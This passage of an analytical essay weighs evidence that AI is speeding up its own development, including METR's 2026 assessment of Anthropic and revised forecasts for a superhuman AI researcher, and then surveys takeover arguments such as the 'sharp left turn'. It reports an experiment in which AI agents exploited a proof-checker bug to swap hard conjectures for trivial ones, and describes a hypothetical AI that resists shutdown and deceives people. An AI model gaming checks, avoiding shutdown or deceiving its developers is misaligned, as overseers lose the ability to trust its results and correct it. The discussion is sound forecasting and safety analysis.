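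### Four paths and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues ask the same question about the whole range from AGI, which they define as matching the median adult, to an ASI that outperforms large organisations of experts. They describe four paths, and AI could advance along all of them at once.

The most familiar path is scaling, which means more chips, larger models and more data. Performance has often improved along a predictable curve as these grow, so this is the only path with a past trend that forecasters can extend. Scaling also involves a great deal of invention, most of it in small steps. Better algorithms supply a factor of three in the roughly 11-fold yearly growth of effective compute. If algorithms stopped improving, three years of growth would be about 50-fold instead of 1,400-fold.

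A second path is a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from improving present methods, for example by giving a language model better long-term memory. They report fairly broad agreement that current methods are not enough even for AGI, but many researchers are working on the known gaps and may close them by adding components. A paradigm shift might involve a completely different kind of network, or chips that work more like neurons. Nobody can forecast when that would happen, although companies would presumably look harder for a new paradigm if scaling stalled.

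AI could also get past human level through large groups of human-level AIs, which would need chips and a good way to organise the work. The last path is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues compare with three kinds of human evolution:

- **Genetic:** AI improves its own code or the design of its chips.
- **Cultural:** AI produces proofs, tools and training data that later AIs can use, so they don't have to repeat the work.
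- **Cooperative:** AIs specialise, and the resources this saves pay for more AIs and further specialisation.

Self-improvement makes it harder to separate resources from invention, because it would let a company use computing power to produce inventions. Training a human researcher takes years, but a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work. This would increase only the amount of thinking, and experiments would still take time.

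Genewein and colleagues also list seven obstacles. They regard the importance of each as an open question.

| Obstacle | How more resources might help | What a new method might do |
|---|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Generate data in simulations | Learn more from each example |
| Cost of chips, energy and materials | Reinvest the money AI earns | Do the same work with less |
| Limits of today's neural networks | Pay for more research | Add components or replace the design |
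| Research gets harder | Run more AI researchers | Choose better experiments |
| Abstraction barrier: AI may be unable to form new concepts | Run larger groups of AIs | Form concepts from raw data and experiments |
| Evaluation problem: nobody can reliably score superhuman work | Use AI to help with checking | Score general ability above human level |
| Deliberate slowdown | Little, since the limit is political | Little, for the same reason |

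They think increasing difficulty may be only a minor obstacle once hundreds of thousands of AI researchers are at work. They are less sure about data. Good human-written text may run out this decade, and repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. But a model can use extra computing power to improve its answers, and the next model can learn from the best of them. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in a similar way.

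### Why computing power is enough only in theory

In theory, a company could go from AGI to ASI with computing power alone. One can think of intelligence as a search for an explanation that fits the evidence or a plan that works. A simple program could try every possible explanation, starting with the shortest. With more computing power, it would keep improving and eventually come arbitrarily close to AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible intelligence score.

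Brute-force search scales poorly with program length. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, so each additional bit doubles the search. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the search can cover programs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits longer each year. After a century of such growth, it could examine programs about 332 bits longer than it can today, which is enough for roughly 40 extra characters of text.

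Real systems avoid most of the search. A chess program ignores nearly all possible sequences of moves because it has learned which positions look promising. Assumptions like these make a search practical, but they can also rule out the right answer, and a faster computer won't fix that. Genewein and colleagues conclude that in practice a fixed design eventually reaches a limit, and that further progress needs new ideas as well as more computing power. They think today's models reach a similar limit fairly quickly when given more time to work on a problem.

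This is a good argument against extending one fixed method indefinitely, but it gives no reason to expect a long pause at human level. The limit might be far above human level, and AI developers change their methods all the time. One new method was training models to reason at length, and progress in mathematics and programming sped up around the time companies adopted it.

Genewein and colleagues allow one important exception, in which individual AIs stop improving at about human level but companies keep adding computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of copies of a given model that its owners can run may grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 10,000 copies would become more than six million in two years. If they worked together well enough, they could be superhuman as a group.

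The cost of running AI would probably keep falling too. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so many organisations could afford work that only the richest companies can afford now. Some of this saving would come from better algorithms, so it depends on continued research even if frontier ability has stalled.

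Groups of AIs have some advantages over groups of people. Copies of the same model can share what they have learned directly, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. But today's groups of AIs gain mostly from working in parallel, with little true specialisation, and copies may share the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues therefore ask which kinds of problem a group can solve better than its members working alone.

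A 2026 mathematics project shows how much parallel work can do without any teamwork. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems. In early October, OpenAI published results on 372 of them, just over 9%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million. No human could have read all the relevant literature, let alone attempted every problem. But the problems were already separate, whereas a new scientific theory or a company's strategy is much harder to divide.

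### Learning on the job and learning from less

Most current models stop learning when training ends because developers freeze their parameters. A model's findings from a month-long project are lost unless they stay in its working memory or notes. Continual learning would let AI keep getting better at a job for years, as human employees do, without forgetting older skills.

The strongest reason to think AI needs to learn on the job is that much useful knowledge is available only there. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn from mistakes inside real organisations, which takes time, and that people may not tolerate those mistakes. Cotra suggests that AI might instead learn general skills from games, code and work inside AI companies, and then apply them elsewhere. Narayanan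 agrees that if this worked, it would be strong evidence against a speed limit.

A model can also work around this problem by keeping notes and looking things up, and its developer can train the next model on what the current one has learned. If 10,000 copies each work for a month, they gather more than 800 years of experience, and every copy of the next model could benefit from it. Models would learn this way only every few months, which is slower than a person learns from any one mistake, but each round of training might add much more experience.

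Evidence from early 2026 suggests that these substitutes work reasonably well in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. With one or two hours of initial guidance, AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. It still needed reminders about its priorities, and it sometimes lost sight of the larger project in ways obvious to someone who knew little about the project. Better learning would probably have helped, but the AI made months of progress without it.

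A closely related gap is that models need much more data than people do to learn. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day for twenty years hears about 220 million words. Public collections of training text contain as many as three trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a model may train on roughly ten thousand times as much language. The comparison is unfair in some ways to the model, which learns about almost every subject and starts without a brain shaped by evolution. But it suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

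When an AI can practise in a simulator, computing power can make up for inefficient learning, because a company can generate a million more chess games or programming exercises. A company can't do a million more full-sized training runs to teach an AI which training methods work best, so an AI doing that research has to learn as much as possible from a few expensive experiments.

Redwood Research points out that an AI able to use such experiments more efficiently than the best human experts would effectively have research taste at least as good as theirs. In March 2026, this seemed at least several years away at the current rate of progress. The same analysis suggests that taste comes mainly from a model's initial training on large amounts of data, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If so, better taste may require only more of the current work. AI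 could speed up research before its taste is that good, because much progress comes from fairly ordinary ideas, and a very fast engineer with mediocre taste can test many of them.

### Can AI form new concepts?

The abstraction barrier is the possibility that AI trained on human writing can't get beyond human concepts. Alexander Lerchner, who proposed it and co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts because only an experiencing agent can connect symbols to physical reality. This view of the mind is contentious, but people can worry about the barrier without accepting it, because a system that learns from descriptions of the world may simply be bad at finding what they leave out.

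Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as models get today, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would work out general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. They are probably right, but no human of Newton's time worked it out either, and people needed more than two centuries of work and experiments to get from Newton's *Principia* to Einstein's theory. The example would be much stronger evidence of a special weakness in AI if the model could also run the equivalent of two centuries of experiments and still failed.

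Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test in which an AI gets only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said AI would clearly fail it. This is a fair test of one kind of creativity, but it is very demanding, since nearly every physicist of Einstein's time would have failed it too.

The philosopher Margaret Boden's three types of creativity help separate such achievements from more common ones. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in a new way, and exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of ideas. Transformative creativity changes the set of ideas itself, as quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues place most of AI's achievements so far in the first two categories.

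The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a clear example of exploration. The conjecture concerns functions made of polynomials that move points around in space. If such a function never squashes space flat at any point, the conjecture claims that it never sends two different points to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the mathematician Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that Claude Fable did work leading to this function:

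*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*a*, *b*, *c*), where

- *a* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *b* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- *c* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The test for squashing is the Jacobian determinant, and *F* passes because its determinant is −2 everywhere. But *F* sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone who knows school algebra can check in a few minutes. At the second point, *a* is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and *b* and *c* are both zero.

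Finding the function was much harder. Tao calculates that a typical function of this degree would need 1,329 coefficients to cancel out, while a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so brute force had very little chance. Mathematicians have since explained the example in geometric terms. The AI found something that people had missed for decades, but people had invented the problem and the language it used.

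Other results from 2026 look more like new combinations of known ideas. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In comments published by OpenAI, the mathematician Noga Alon praised the elegant use of existing tools from algebraic number theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick in two of the October solutions. Sauer had borrowed the trick from another branch of mathematics to use in unexpected places, and was stunned to see it solve two problems that "could not be farther apart".

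The proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus, is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced in October 2026 that the company's models had proved it. The result also proves the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little space is needed to turn a needle around, and mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before.

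This proof had to cover every possible case, whereas a counterexample can be a single lucky find. Only 21% of the results in the October release were counterexamples, so that release was not mainly lucky finds either. AI had clearly gone beyond what mathematicians knew, and on some famous problems it had proved more than they had in decades of work.

It is less clear whether it also invented important new concepts. OpenAI calls the manuscripts a form of "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that the October papers contain clever new ideas and expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with those ideas once they understand them. It can take years to recognise an important concept, so two months without an obvious one is little evidence for the barrier. Much of the best human mathematics also combines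 existing ideas, and an AI that never invented a concept could still outdo almost every mathematician.

The stronger reservation is that people chose the problems. They selected the 4,000 open questions, and Mathew prompted the one about the Jacobian conjecture. In physics, OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* describes how Nathaniel Craig worked with GPT-6 Astra to turn an idea into a detailed proof. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that progress takes more than answers, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. A SAR would have to choose good questions as well as answer them, and the 2026 results provide much less evidence about the ability to choose them.

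Even an AI with excellent new concepts would have to test some of them in physical experiments, which are limited by the speed of chemical reactions and biological processes. AI research is less constrained by this because most of its experiments run on computers. New concepts about algorithms could therefore come quickly even while progress in biology remained slow.

### Judging work that people can't match

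Mathematics has an unusual advantage because checking a proof doesn't require the ability to find it. The models finished their local smoothing proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the earlier results came with complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI withdrew three of the October proofs and repaired fourteen others, and they consider this normal in advanced mathematics. People could find these errors because mathematicians largely agree on what a correct proof is.

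Without such a standard, training may reward the wrong thing (the evaluation problem). The harder an AI works to raise its score, the more likely it is to find a flaw in the scoring, and human judges can't reliably correct the score when the work is beyond their abilities.

Even proof checking can fail this way. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became too hard, one agent discovered that a bug in the checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents picked up the trick and used it on problems they couldn't solve. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. This suggests that AI can help to police AI, but the experiment gave the objectors no power to stop the cheating.

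Redwood Research's tests show a clear difference between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. For software tasks that AI can check easily and that need few new ideas, the essay estimated a time horizon between one month and several years. On these tasks, an AI can write tests, run them and keep fixing its mistakes. This answers one of Narayanan's doubts, at least for software. In the 2025 conversation with Cotra, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make AI reliable, but said that a slow, expensive agent that reliably planned a wedding would be "super convincing". By early 2026, slow, repeated checking had produced something similar in programming, though not in wedding planning.

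The results on AI research were much weaker. Redwood Research gave the AI a training-related problem on which people had already made a lot of progress, and it advanced the work as much as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. One person ran these tests with models from early 2026, so newer models would probably do better. Still, no published score on the Remote Labor Index had reached 50% by November.

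Redwood Research distinguishes tasks the AI can check while it works from tasks only its developer can check during training. Performance seems to fall most when the AI can no longer check its own work. Giving the AI better tools for finding its own mistakes might therefore close some of the gap without a new theory of evaluation.

To measure AI above human level, Genewein and colleagues suggest that AIs could compete with one another, as chess programs do, or that one AI could set problems for another. Developers could also score AI by whether it makes real scientific progress. That is much harder to fake than a good exam result, but the feedback is slow and rare. None of these methods yet measures general ability.

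AI research is easier to judge than most professions, because a company can measure whether a new training method improves its models. The measurement may be expensive, and a higher test score may not mean a better model, but the AI can be trained to improve on it. More training of the present kind could therefore produce a SAR, while a TED-AI, which must match top experts in fields such as diplomacy and business strategy, could require better ways to judge its work.

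## 2026: measuring whether AI speeds up its own development

A company can measure whether its models are improving faster than they used to. Faster improvement alone is weak evidence of a coming jump, because extra chips or staff can cause it. The evidence would be stronger if AI's own work accounted for a speed-up beyond what extra chips and staff can explain. If AI's contribution kept growing as the models improved, the loop Good described would have started.

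Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold for AI speeding up its own development. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

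"Faster" can mean faster than last year or faster than the company would be without AI. Suppose research has become so hard that, without AI, progress would fall to 80% of last year's pace. If AI makes research 25% faster, the company moves at last year's pace, so its records show no acceleration even though the progress multiplier is 1.25.

A single large gain can also look like acceleration. If a company's models usually gain 15 points a year on some index, and one year a much bigger model adds an extra 10, that year's gain is 25 points and the next year's is 15 again. If AI were speeding up the research, gains in later years would be larger too, so it takes several models to distinguish acceleration from a one-time gain.

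### Surveys and lines of code

The obvious test is to let some people use AI and not others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by 20%. It began a larger experiment that August, but METR (2026) judged the results unreliable because many more programmers than before refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Programmers who gain the most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, which would make its benefits look too small.

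Surveys avoid this problem but rely on impressions. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew that people had misjudged such gains before, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse.

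Code is easier to count. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. In July, METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold rise would imply for researchers' total output. Let *β* be the share of their time that coding took before AI, *g* the speed-up on coding, and *σ* a measure of how easily code can substitute for their other work. If researchers divide their time well, their total gain *U* and the rise in code *M* are

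*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

*M* = *g*^*σ* ÷ *U*^(*σ* − 1)

Nobody knows *σ*, but with *M* = 8 it has little effect on the total gain. If coding took half their time, the gain is 2.7 times when *σ* is 0.5 and 2.9 times when *σ* is 2. The share of time spent coding matters much more. With *σ* close to 1, the gain is 1.9 times if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3 times if it took 70%. If AI writes longer or worse code than people do, the true gain is smaller.

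### Time horizons

METR also tracks what models can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

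That is extremely fast, but it continues an existing trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, already put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. By November the pace hadn't dropped. AI's help may be part of the reason, but a steady trend can't show that.

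The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. METR's original analysis treated the human time for each task as exactly known, although some estimates came from only a few people and others from guesswork. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could affect the doubling time and has not been tested.

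### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they also examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

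The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The analysis compared its growth between March 2024 and October 2025 with its growth since then.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
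| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

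Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to keep confidential details from helping its rivals move faster, which is a plausible reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The 80% figure depends mainly on METR's judgement of evidence that readers can't see, though they can at least see the data behind the 1.9 figure on a graph.

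Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI had sped up its research substantially but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has now met both conditions of its policy.

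### A delayed version of OpenAI's speed-up?

A good rival explanation is that Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. In a comment posted on his running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), after METR's study came out, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has had one doubling, and nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's, because the assistants of 2024 weren't good enough.

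This would explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already sped up. It is also partly compatible with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about the current pace. OpenAI's faster trend lasted a long time without much help from AI, so the persistence of Anthropic's doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible. METR may have decisive evidence in the redacted material, but nostalgebraist's explanation is hard to rule out from public data.

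Another possibility is that a single larger model accounts for much of the gain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a step up with Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, and no change in the rate afterwards, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them, so they are probably different versions of the same models, which would leave the graph with even fewer independent points than it seems to have. METR's conclusion that there was more than a jump looks right, but there are too few models to tell how much of the gain was a jump and how much was lasting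 acceleration.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

A month before METR's study, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, except for Argon's above-trend score, which the company credited to extra chips and investment. In November, however, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases, which seems to suggest otherwise.

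The October result is fairly similar in kind to METR's, because both rely on how quickly an index of test scores rises. But they use different indexes and cover different models. Outsiders analysed METR's data, which included unreleased models, whereas Google assessed itself. The companies themselves may also differ. If chips account for a larger share of Google's progress than of Anthropic's, the same help from AI would raise Google's index less.

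Kavukcuoglu's remark is not a measurement of either kind, and it gives no baseline. AI could have been a major factor while the index stayed on trend, because progress might otherwise have slowed. The remark also covers the pace of releases, which can become more frequent without total improvement per year increasing. He made it several weeks after the October report, about a product his company was selling. So the two Google statements are compatible, and neither gives a progress multiplier to compare with Anthropic's.

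### Why 1.7 times is a lot

The AI Futures Project, whose model simulates AI taking over first coding and then research, treated METR's result as a major surprise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. METR's uncertainty also applies to this estimate. The same calculation would give 1.2 if total progress were only 1.3 times as fast, and 2.4 if it were three times as fast.

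To make progress 1.7 times as fast, staff must become much more than 1.7 times as productive. Overall progress comes from better software and more chips, and AI research mostly speeds up software improvement. Finding better software takes experiments as well as people. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so quadrupling labour on the same chips only doubles the rate at which software improves.

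If, as in Genewein and colleagues' 2026 figures, hardware and spending raise effective compute 3.75-fold a year and better algorithms raise it another threefold, the total is about 3.5 doublings a year, 1.9 from hardware and spending and 1.6 from algorithms. To reach 1.7 times that pace with the same growth in hardware and spending, a company needs about 5.9 doublings a year, 4.0 of them from algorithms. Algorithms must then improve about 2.54 times as fast as before, which takes 2.54², or about 6.5, times as much labour.

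| Speed of total progress | Speed of software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 6.5 times |
| 2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

Staff who were merely 1.7 times as productive would speed up total progress by only about 14%.

Cotra first estimates that doubling total progress would take 4 to 9 times as much labour, then raises this to perhaps 10 because a company that moves faster also uses up the easy improvements faster. A tenfold gain is as if every researcher had ten days to work for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since people in large teams waste effort and get in each other's way.

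Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match. This offers some support, but both numbers are rough. If coding took half of researchers' time, METR's calculation from lines of code would also imply the table's first row for the spring. Either AI's contribution grew enormously between spring and autumn, or at least one of these methods is very inaccurate.

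### The new forecast for 2027

A 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts that the chance of an acceleration that large by then was less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive. Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller acceleration in 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz.

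Lifland and colleagues then estimated again when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in staff productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
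| Extend the growing research benefit of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress can accelerate on its own | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Requiring that AI's help was only 1.2-fold in May 2026 delays the date in the last row, because it rules out many of the runs in which AI's help grew fastest.

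The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extend recent trends at Anthropic, and several depend on the same test scores or on what its staff say. To match METR's result, the filtered model discards nearly all of its runs and relies on the few that remain. If its equations are wrong, those few may match November by luck. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had missed so badly but reached no strong conclusion. On the other hand, most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they could easily be too slow.

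All of the forecasters now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development a lot. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Previously, even Kokotajlo gave a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's study was the largest single reason for the change.

An earlier SAR doesn't necessarily mean a jump after it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes this distinction by splitting self-improvement into three links:

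- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because a moderate rise in test scores brought a large rise in useful work.
- **More labour produces more research.** A twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck views, but chips could still become the limit later.
- **More research produces better AI.** This link looks only slightly stronger, because AI's labour seems to explain most of the recent gain.

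Davidson therefore considers early automation of AI research much more likely than he did before, but an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely, and he is still unsure whether one will happen. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating by itself, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

Davidson's caution seems right. A company can raise its multiplier from 1 to 2 by giving AI the work that is easiest to automate, so that increase is weak evidence about what happens when only the hardest work is left.

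### Work without a right answer

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best. A model could therefore improve quickly on the index while its judgement about what to research improves much more slowly.

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on capability.

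METR's November tests partly support them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks, but the gap between these and checkable tasks can still widen if models improve faster on the checkable ones. Owen (2026) answers the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

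The useless evaluations are some evidence against the February 2027 date. In the typical run behind that date, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and a median researcher could probably design at least one useful evaluation. The comparison isn't exact, because METR tested public models and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. But if AI's research taste is lower than in the filtered model, the SAR stage is further away, even if Anthropic's coding has sped up as much as METR thinks.

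Doubts like these have recently been a poor guide to timing. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public were the furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

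However, FrontierMath tests problems with checkable answers, so the forecasting error there provides little evidence about research taste. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the same period, which is a reason not to correct for the general tendency to underestimate progress by simply adopting the earliest forecast date.

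## 2019 to 2026: how jumps enter arguments about AI takeover

If a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027, companies will have little time to work out how to control whatever it builds. Jumps are also worrying because safety methods that worked on one AI might fail on the next, and because there might be no smaller disaster beforehand to alert people to the danger.

Each of these problems comes from a different kind of jump. Suppose a company trains ten models in a month, each slightly better than the last. It gets ten chances to see a safety method fail, but only about three days to understand each failure. If it instead works for a year and produces one model that is ten steps ahead, it has plenty of time but no intermediate models to learn from.

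### The sharp left turn

Alignment means giving an AI the goals its developers intend. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. He expected some team to build an AI that works well far outside its training and learns enough physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the whole world. At that point its good behaviour would turn out to be shallow. He called this a "sharp left turn".

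He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to follow instructions, answer moral questions correctly and let certain characters remove them from a game, so OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one AI becomes much more general. Everything it learned about thinking clearly still works, but it starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives people when that helps.

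The main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people evolved hunger and sexual desire instead of a wish to have as many descendants as possible. That worked until people became clever enough to invent contraception. People could now plan their lives around leaving descendants, but hardly anyone does.

Soares also explains why he expects abilities and goals to behave differently. Many kinds of training produce the same accurate ways of thinking, because these are useful whatever the AI is trying to do. Nothing similar makes its goals match the ones its developers want, and almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on.

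In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano objects that developers can keep training an AI as it improves, so they don't have to align a weak AI and hope that its goals survive a huge rise in intelligence. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. In his view, humans carefully bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably have those traits across the present range of human ability, though the method might break down far above it.

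A commenter on Soares's essay asked why an AI should become good at pursuing its own goals at about the same time as it becomes superhuman at science. Even if both depend on the same underlying principles, one might come much later. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, but people learned to produce enormous amounts of energy without learning to produce enormous amounts of matter. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than abilities do, and suggests that which case holds depends partly on how closely people supervise the AI.

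The difference between abilities and goals is plausible, but it doesn't imply that the turn will be sharp. If an AI's abilities spread to new fields one at a time, some of its good behaviour should fail while it is still too weak to do much harm. Soares admits that his view is hard to test in advance, and that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. He may still be right, but his claim that the change will be sudden depends heavily on one example, human evolution.

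### Having to get it right the first time

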